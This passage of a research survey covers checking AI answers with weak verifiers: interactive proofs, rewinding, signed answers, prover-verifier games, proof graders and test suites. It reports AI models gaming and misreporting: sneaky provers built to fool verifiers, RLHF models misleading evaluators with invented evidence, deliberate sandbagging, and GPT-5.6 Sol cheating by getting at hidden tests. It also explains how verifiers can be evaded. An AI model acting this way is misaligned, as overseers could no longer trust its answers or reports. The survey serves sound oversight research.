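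The table lists Chen and colleagues' four theorems. The number σ sets the error, d is the number of levels, D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and n is the length of the input. Õ(·) is O(·) with logarithmic factors also left out.

| What the theorem assumes | Soundness | Soundness error | Verifier's oracle questions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, one level of questions | Statistical | 2^−σ | O(σ/ε) | Õ(D) |
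| ε-robust, d levels | Statistical | 2^−σ | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(dD) |
| ε-robust, d levels, secure hash functions | Computational | 1/2 | O(1/ε) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle, secure cryptography | Computational | Negligible | 1 | O(log n) |

### How realistic is robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people make mistakes, and Li and colleagues argue similarly for stability. For tasks that aren't robust, Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

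Redundancy doesn't help when every question matters. Suppose 99 lawyers vote on each of a contract's 1,000 clauses, and all of them would reject clause 700. The prover can get that clause passed by falsifying 50 of the 99,000 answers, or about 0.05%. A checker would need to ask almost 6,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of catching this, whereas one lawyer could review the entire contract by answering 1,000. Chen and colleagues list a precise theory of when redundancy produces robustness as an open problem.

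Even a majority vote is robust only when the result isn't close. If 4,999 of the 10,000 comments oppose the law, a prover can create a false majority by misreporting two of them. The verifier's 59 checks would then catch the lie about once in 85 attempts. The original theorems require robustness on every input, which a majority vote can't satisfy. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question, but the verifier may not know whether the vote on that input is close.

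Here, a fragile computation lets a false claim pass, which is worse for safety than what happens in the debate protocols for stable arguments, where a fragile argument makes a true claim fail. The verifier could require a wide margin, as Li and colleagues' debate protocol does, but it would then also reject true claims based on close counts.

An honest prover can also fail the spot checks. The theorems assume it can consult the oracle, so its list contains no mistakes. In practice, a model would have to predict the human's answers, and if it matches them 98% of the time, it has only about a 30% chance of passing all 59 checks. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 5% one takes several hundred questions, and the proofs don't cover a verifier that allows mismatches.

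### Restoring the model to an earlier state

The checksums and fingerprints stop the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues' *rewindable interactive proofs* do this more simply, because the verifier can save and restore an AI model's state. The verifier saves the state once the model has worked out its list, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. Restoring the state erases the first question, so the model's second answer can't depend on it. The verifier can then treat the list as if it were a written document, even though the model never sends it. Cross-examination in debate also relies on restoring a saved state, but here there is no opponent to suggest the questions.

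The theorem applies to a computation of S steps with n bits of input and m bits of output, provided that it is ε-robust on that input and that its questions to the oracle are short. The verifier first has to process the description of the computation, which takes about as long as the computation itself but needs to be done only once. After that, each run has the following properties:

- The honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power.
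- The verifier asks the oracle O(1/ε) questions and runs in time Õ(n + m + 1/ε), which hardly depends on S.
- The honest prover's running time is proportional to the length of the computation, apart from a term that depends on ε.

With ε = 5%, the verifier asks 36 questions per run. Five runs, or 180 questions in total, bring the soundness error below 1%. Spot checks alone would need 90 questions, but the proof that the answers lead to the output can also go wrong, so it takes up part of the allowed error.

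This version needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because AI models may weaken the assumptions behind cryptography. They cite results found by AI that are still under review. If correct, these results refute a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems and, building on that, speed up attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography.

In exchange, the verifier needs complete control over the prover's memory. Soundness fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. For example, a model that can write to a file or post to a website could leave itself a note about an earlier question. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices the model makes. A developer that runs the model on its own machines could meet these conditions, but a customer who uses the model over the internet can't restore its state.

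Guan and colleagues timed their protocol on handwritten digits, following the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier with the same design as that experiment's judge. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image was, say, a 5. The verifier ran the protocol once per image, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion. The table gives median times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

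| Oracle answers in the computation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4× | 65× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The verifier saves time only above about seven million answers. This threshold understates the benefit, because the researchers had calculated the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, the drop from 67 million questions to 80 would matter much more than the verifier's computing time. The prover's roughly 60-fold overhead would also shrink if answers took longer to produce.

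In a second test, on a standard hashing task with no oracle, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the prover of Flock, a cryptographic proof system. Part of the speedup came from a lower security setting, which Guan and colleagues consider sufficient because a cheating prover gets only one attempt while the verifier watches, whereas Flock's prover could retry in private without limit.

Both tests measured how much work the protocol requires. The provers were ordinary programs that followed the protocol, so the results provide no evidence about how a language model would behave. Guan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They selected 50 images for which the vote was robust, and with a vote this simple, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by asking roughly 80 questions itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated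 with the answers, but they did not test such a case. They also left saving and restoring the prover's state out of their count, although a real model would have to copy its state before every question.

### Checking a claim while its evidence stays secret

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see the worker's medical records. Cryptographers call a proof *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether such proofs exist for claims that depend on an oracle, such as a physician's opinion of the records. They let the verifier run for as long as the full computation takes, so the earlier impossibility result doesn't apply.

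They prove that the answer is still no in general. Suppose a company claims to have designed a molecule that passes every test in a series of laboratory tests, and wants to keep its structure secret. Either the molecule passes, or no molecule does and the company has made up the results for a molecule that fails. The company can send the same messages in both cases, so the verifier can tell them apart only by having the laboratory test the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any verifier that could catch the lie would therefore also learn the secret from an honest company.

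The proof assumes that the test results are random and unrelated. Real tests have patterns, and a protocol for a particular application might be able to use them. But the theorem rules out any general method, even one that is allowed to reveal part of the secret, as long as the verifier can't recover all of it.

An opponent doesn't help here. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the prover knows it, the opponent and the judge together are equivalent to a single verifier, so the same proof applies.

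Chiesa and colleagues propose solving this problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The physician or laboratory attaches to each question-and-answer pair a digital signature that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The prover then uses a standard zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds signed answers that lead to the claimed conclusion. The verifier does little work and never has to consult the oracle. This method works for every computation, robust or not. It requires secure hash functions and a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key private.

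Chiesa and colleagues also present signatures as an alternative approach to scalable oversight, even where privacy doesn't matter. The benefit is limited when the oracle is human judgment. In the other protocols, a person has to answer only the verifier's questions, but here the prover can't rely on predictions and needs a real signature on every answer. For the contract, a lawyer would have to judge and sign all 1,000 clauses, which is the work oversight was supposed to save. Signatures are more useful when the oracle is a database or a program, where trusted hardware can sign answers with little effort, or when many claims can reuse the same signed answers.

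### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What the verifier has to rely on | How a false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An opponent that can find the mistake and gains by exposing it | The opponent misses the mistake or stays silent |
| Spot checks with checksums or hashes | A robust computation, and secure hash functions in the cryptographic version | A few false answers are enough to change the output |
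| One question to a low-degree oracle | Answers that follow a polynomial, and a trusted source for values between real questions | The answers don't follow the polynomial, or the source is wrong |
| Rewinding | A robust computation and full control of the prover's memory | The prover keeps notes outside the saved state |
| Signed answers | An honest signer, a private key and secure hash functions | Someone signs a false answer or steals the key |

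Single-prover protocols also require a complete description of the computation in advance, so the verifier knows every step but lacks the time to carry them all out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how to perform the task, which is when people would most want help from a stronger model. In a recursive debate, the prover can propose subclaims as it goes, and the judge only has to agree that they settle the claim.

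An opponent matters most when a single mistake is enough to make a claim false. A capable, honest opponent reduces the review of 1,000 clauses to one question for a lawyer, and no single-prover protocol can match that without a further assumption about the lawyer's judgments. The opponent contributes much less when a claim is false only if many answers are wrong. In Li and colleagues' protocol for stable arguments, the opponent calculates weights and picks a subclaim at random. If the calculation is feasible, a trusted program could in principle do the same, and the developer would not need a second model.

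## Can models be trained to give answers a weak checker can trust?

A sound protocol is useful only if the model can supply the evidence it requires. A model may answer a question correctly but have no proof of its answer, or explain it in a way that the verifier can't follow. Researchers have tried to train models to give answers that a weaker party can check. Some train only the prover, against a fixed verifier. Others train both, which can be done even for tasks where nobody can write down a check, but then there is no proof that the learned check is sound.

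### Training a model to pass a fixed check

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the verifier is a hand-specified algorithm that questions the model about every answer. It has to be sound against every prover. Researchers separately measure how often the trained model can convince it on a particular distribution of questions.

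For example, suppose a model gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. It can prove this with the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger. The verifier checks the sum and checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198. If the model gave 9 instead, it could not produce such a proof, because any sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

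Training can't weaken this check, because the verifier never changes. Poor training only makes the protocol less complete. If a model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions, its users have no verified answers to the other 10%, but they know which questions those are.

The drawback is that someone must already have a sound check for the task. Nobody has a sound way to check, for example, whether a program does what a customer described in English. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore suggests that interactive proofs will scale best to practical systems if the verifier learns the protocol too.

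### Letting the verifier learn

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained both the prover and the verifier. In one task, the verifier must decide whether a small image contains a blue plus sign, but it can examine only part of the image. The prover sees the whole image and sends the verifier one message. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when there is a blue plus and oppose each other when there isn't.

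After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked that patch and output "no".

Whether the game leads to a sound check depends on which player first commits to a strategy for all questions. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight versions of the game, which reduce to four cases.

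| Who settles on a strategy first | What an equilibrium can look like |
|---|---|
| The prover | Its messages carry no information, because the verifier would use any clue to spot false claims |
| Both at once, before seeing the question | The verifier may ignore the prover, and neither side can improve on this alone |
| Anyone, if the verifier already knows the question | The verifier may always give that question's answer without checking anything |
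| The verifier, before seeing the question | The check is complete and sound |

A verifier that moves first must account for the best possible lie. If it would accept a false claim, it would do better by switching to a sound check, because the prover's best response to a sound check is to send correct proofs. This argument assumes that the verifier could learn a complete and sound check, and that the prover always finds its best response.

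The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, as in prover-estimator debate, but here the trusted side, the verifier, commits to its strategy first, so a single verifier has to withstand every prover.

Training only approximates this. Computing how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier would have taken too much computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn. They didn't trust the verifier's accuracy during training, because it might have depended on a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that gives away a false claim. After training, they froze the verifier and tested it by training the prover further against it and by optimizing the messages directly to fool it.

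In the plus-sign task, the frozen verifier rejected every false claim from the improved prover and 99% of those backed by optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. Both verifiers accepted every true claim. (The tables label the rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, so they must be the share of false claims rejected.) Anil and colleagues add that the verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

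### A helpful prover and a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school math problems. They found that training a model only to reach the right answer made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

Their method gives one large model two roles. The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the *sneaky prover* tries to write convincing solutions with a wrong answer. The verifier is a much smaller model, about a thousandth of the prover's size in the main experiment, measured by training compute. Each round of training has three steps:

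1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out solutions and receives rewards. If a solution scores above average, the prover gains the score when the answer suits its role and loses it when it doesn't. A solution that scores below average earns a fixed penalty.
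3. They stop once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. They then reset both models and add the new solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In an early solution, it added 45 and 90 to get 110 and multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150. In a later one, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons and charged each person $100. Every other step was correct, but the right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

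Kirchner and colleagues also found tells. Under a different reward, the two roles developed such distinct styles that a tiny network could distinguish them, so a verifier could score well by recognizing the style without checking the math. Under the reward described above, the tiny network could still distinguish the roles in the first round but did no better than chance in the last.

To test the verifiers, the team trained new provers to play only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. An attack succeeded when the prover was usually wrong but the verifier still scored it highly. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4 when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

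A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Training with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size was unstable and produced nonsense.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors judged the original model's solutions fairly reliably. They became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. Their speed and accuracy improved from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

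Half the helpful prover's solutions that people saw were wrong, but these were mistakes by a model trained to give correct answers. The only evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, whose accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. If the decline is real, attacks developed against a small model also worked on people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn about this risk, since such games train a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker party.

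The method also requires a known answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility would carry over to questions without known answers, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

### The legibility tax

Training the helpful prover for clarity reduced its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another write up the solution.

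Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a *solver* for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and tries to write convincing solutions with a different one.

In Kirchner and colleagues' definition, completeness required the helpful prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee consider this unnatural, because a model can give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others. They use three separate conditions:

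- *Completeness*: if the translator's answer is right, the verifier accepts its solution.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.
- *Faithfulness*: the translator gives the same answer as the solver.

They prove that a verifier-first equilibrium of their game satisfies all three, and that any translator and verifier that satisfy them are part of such an equilibrium. In the experiment, the solver and translators were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

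| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But this comparison probably overstates how much the separation contributes, because the single prover had to write its final solution without any preliminary reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main reason for its low score.

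The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator preserves those wrong answers, writing a tidy solution for each. The theorem allows for this because a sound verifier would reject those solutions. In training, the researchers also penalized the translator for making a wrong answer highly convincing. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they don't report how many wrong solutions the trained verifier accepts.

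They also didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt that people would. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the numbers are 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The sneaky solution contains no false calculation, so a reader can find the error only by checking the answer against the question.

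### When the verifier can ask questions

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day compared this with other arrangements. With ideal players, a single message lets the verifier settle problems in NP, many rounds of questions extend this to PSPACE, and questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other extends it to NEXP.

They also found that Anil and colleagues' equilibrium result covers only provers that always send the same message about the same question, and verifiers that choose at random among fixed rules. Without these restrictions, for some problems that have a sound check, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

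Their own version fixes this by changing each side's objective. Let L₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and L₀ its highest on any false one. The verifier minimizes L₁ + L₀ and the prover minimizes L₁ − L₀. If a valid proof system exists for the problem, the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems. The theorem concerns worst-case error, whereas ordinary training reduces average error.

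Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment asked whether two small graphs are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. The verifier was too weak to tell by itself, but it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly when it could ask questions. One simple strategy that works is to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. The verifier can't do this if it can't send messages, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Neither debate nor the version with two separated provers improved the verifier's accuracy.

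The second experiment was closer to practical oversight. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. The faulty programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from the two protocols that let the verifier question either one prover or two separated provers.

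This ranking depended partly on the training method. The researchers trained the models on conversations in which the verifier decided correctly, so a verifier that started out rejecting most programs saw few examples of acceptance and became even more reluctant to accept. When they replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers, the verifier trained alone improved greatly. Under every protocol, the verifier also got fewer programs wrong in all ten attempts, and debate did particularly well on this measure. Comparisons of protocols may therefore partly reflect how well each protocol suits the training method.

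### Checking the proof and the criticism

Most of the math experiments above count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. This misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and it doesn't work for proofs, which may have no final number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and another to grade them.

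The verifier writes a critique listing the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for a fatal flaw. The first version learned to match mathematicians' scores, but it could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the problems in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for an accurate score by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique.

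On held-out proofs, average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement after the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so the true improvement may be smaller. The meta-verifier also guards mainly against invented flaws, while the greater danger for soundness is a real flaw that the verifier never mentions.

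The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus up to 0.24 for a self-assessment that agrees with the verifier. If a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier finds, admitting the flaw earns up to 0.24 and denying it earns nothing. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, denying it earns up to 1 and admitting it earns only 0.76. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find.

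As the proofs improved, labeling them by hand became too slow. In the last two rounds, the verifier wrote several critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported a problem. If enough confirmed critiques gave a proof the lowest score it received, that score became the label. If no critique identified a genuine problem, the proof was labeled correct. If every critique missed a flaw, training on the resulting label would teach the next verifier to accept similar flaws. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

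In the final test, the system started with 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It refined the best ones until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were complete. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
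| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that the model can write proofs, but much weaker evidence of how often the verifier accepts a false one. Only four of the 24 graded proofs fell short, and for these the model "typically" identified the real problems.

The 64 checks also all came from the model that wrote the proofs, so they can't expose a kind of flaw that it never recognizes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured how often each of two open models gave a proof the same grade on every attempt. The share fell steadily but slowly as the number of attempts rose from one to seven. Repetition has some value because some verdicts vary by chance, but a grader that accepts the same false proof all seven times still counts as perfectly consistent.

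Li and colleagues call this training debate-like because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. But the proof-writing model starts out as a copy of the verifier, so the verifier is not weaker than the model it checks. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can check work at its own level, which is easier than overseeing a stronger model.

### A measured rate is not a bound

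If a verifier rejects all 1,000 wrong solutions sampled from a sneaky prover, a tester can be 95% confident that the *false-accept rate*, the share of invalid answers that a checker accepts, is below 0.3% for that prover. The test puts no upper limit on soundness error, which is the highest false-accept rate over all provers, because another prover may have found a kind of mistake that the verifier always overlooks.

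Kirchner and colleagues' attacks show that a verifier's measured error rate can stop applying once a new prover trains against it. Each verifier had learned to separate correct solutions from earlier provers' incorrect ones. In a successful attack, a new prover trained against the frozen verifier until more than 80% of its solutions were wrong. Two of the three attacks had to meet a stricter test, in which 95% of the solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers. Their attacks roughly measure how much training it takes to fool a verifier.

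A limit on the attacker's effort may sound like computational soundness, but that covers every method a bounded prover could use and relies on a stated problem being hard. A failed attack covers one starting model, one reward and one number of training steps. A different method might succeed with less effort. (How optimization finds invalid answers that pass a check is a subject of its own.)

The equilibrium theorems don't remove the difficulty. To confirm that a trained verifier is part of a verifier-first equilibrium, someone has to show that it has no weakness a better prover could exploit, which means proving that it is sound. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which training on average errors also controls the worst error, but they note that these conditions don't always hold and warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

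A learned verifier can be provably sound in a restricted setting. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learning algorithm discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples, then accepts a proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate is never discarded, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty proof, whoever wrote it, but it may reject valid ones. According to the theorem, the number of examples needed to keep such rejections rare grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A network with just 100 on-off settings has about 10^30 possible configurations, each of which is a candidate.

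## What goes wrong when a checker accepts invalid answers?

An invalid answer is one that doesn't meet the requirement behind the check. A checker may accept one because it misapplies its rule, because the rule is weaker than the requirement, or because the written requirement differs from what its writer meant.

Readers sometimes accept an invalid mathematical proof because they miss a faulty step, even though the rule they are applying, that every step must follow, is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company had been confident in one of these proofs, which later turned out to be incorrect. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on such problems as hard to establish without expert review.

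A weak rule lets invalid answers through even when the checker applies it perfectly. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that squares a number and tests it on 0 and 2. A function that doubles the number passes both tests. Real evaluators had the same problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where they had ten minutes to judge programs written by a language model. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset that the programming task came from.

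The third case, a misstated requirement, is common when people translate a claim into a formal language. The proof-checking language Lean has a type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If someone uses this type for a company's income and spending, Lean will accept a correct proof that income minus spending is never negative, even though the company can lose money, because the theorem uses a subtraction that never goes below 0.

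A subtler mismatch occurs in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a written version and a Lean version, which *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares. One lemma in the written version gives an estimate that requires control over four extra derivatives of a certain function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean theorem is weaker, so Lean's acceptance of it doesn't establish the written lemma.

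A sound protocol protects only against errors in applying the checker's rules for accepting answers. An opponent in a debate can point out a faulty step, but it has nothing to refute if an incorrect program passes its tests or a correct proof establishes the wrong theorem. Someone has to check, outside the protocol, that the rules match the requirement and that the requirement matches what people want.

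### How search finds the exceptions

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of invalid answers. If a model submits N invalid answers, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^N.

If a checker has a 1% chance of accepting each invalid answer, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 is 63%. A developer can cause this without intending any deception, by generating many answers to a question and keeping one that passes.

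| False-accept rate | 10 invalid attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The share of accepted answers that are invalid also depends on how often the model finds a valid one. If a checker accepts every valid answer and 1% of invalid ones, about 1% of the answers it accepts are invalid on easy questions, where half the attempts are valid. On hard questions, where only one attempt in 1,000 is valid, about 91% of accepted answers are invalid. The checker is therefore much less reliable on the questions for which people most need a stronger model.

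This arithmetic treats wrong acceptances as random, but most checkers tend to miss particular kinds of error. One reviewer might overlook 1 in 100 errors at random, while another catches everything except mistakes in units, which make up 1% of the errors. Both have a false-accept rate of 1%, but a model that happened to make more mistakes in units would get more of its wrong answers past the second reviewer.

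Training can produce a model whose wrong answers often pass the check, because it rewards whatever passes. Suppose that a checker misses only mistakes in units, that 1% of a model's wrong answers contain such mistakes, and that each round of training doubles the odds of this kind of error relative to the others. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, and 56% of the model's wrong answers pass. The 1% pass rate measured before training was accurate for that model, but training has since selected for errors that pass the check.

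### Training against a weak supervisor

The sneaky provers described earlier received rewards for fooling a verifier. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when developers want only correct answers but measure correctness imperfectly. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the rewards approximate people's approval.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward imitated the human evaluators fairly well. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per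 program. The reward's correlation with an evaluator's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a question about a passage and ten minutes for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-accept rate, before and after |
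|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-accept rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question about a passage had only two possible answers, so the model defended the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test before training, but some now passed all of them.

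The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning was not harmful in itself.

The models in these older experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked alone and under time pressure, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests in the dataset, an average of 34, so some of the programs counted as correct may have been wrong.

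In 2026, Ryd and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the model was already giving bad answers on purpose. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes the study as a contest between two teams. One team trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to. The other team tried to restore its performance in olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, using only ten answers known to be correct and supervision from a much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B.

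| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, graded by the weak supervisor | Almost none in nearly all mathematics runs |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B's answers | 40% in mathematics |
| Imitating the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

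With reinforcement learning alone, the model mostly learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, which raised its rewards without improving its accuracy. Rewarding it only for matching the ten correct answers also failed, because the model never tried a correct answer and so never earned a reward.

A supervisor's grades can only favor some of the answers the model already produces, and here nearly all of those were wrong. Demonstrations make the model try other kinds of answers, and a persuasive mistake can't affect even a mediocre demonstration. Once the model started producing correct answers, the weak supervisor's grades were good enough to reinforce them.

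The result is encouraging for oversight by weak supervisors, but the conditions were favorable. The tasks were short, and the researchers had instilled the bad behavior through narrow training, so it may have been easier to remove than behavior a model develops on its own. When the model could detect whether it was in training, the combined method with the weakest supervisor recovered only 36% in mathematics.

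### Test suites and the two kinds of error

Software tests are the most widely used automatic check on the work of AI models, and an evaluation in June 2026 provides unusually direct evidence of how far accepted work can differ from valid work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of tasks, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

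METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
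| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
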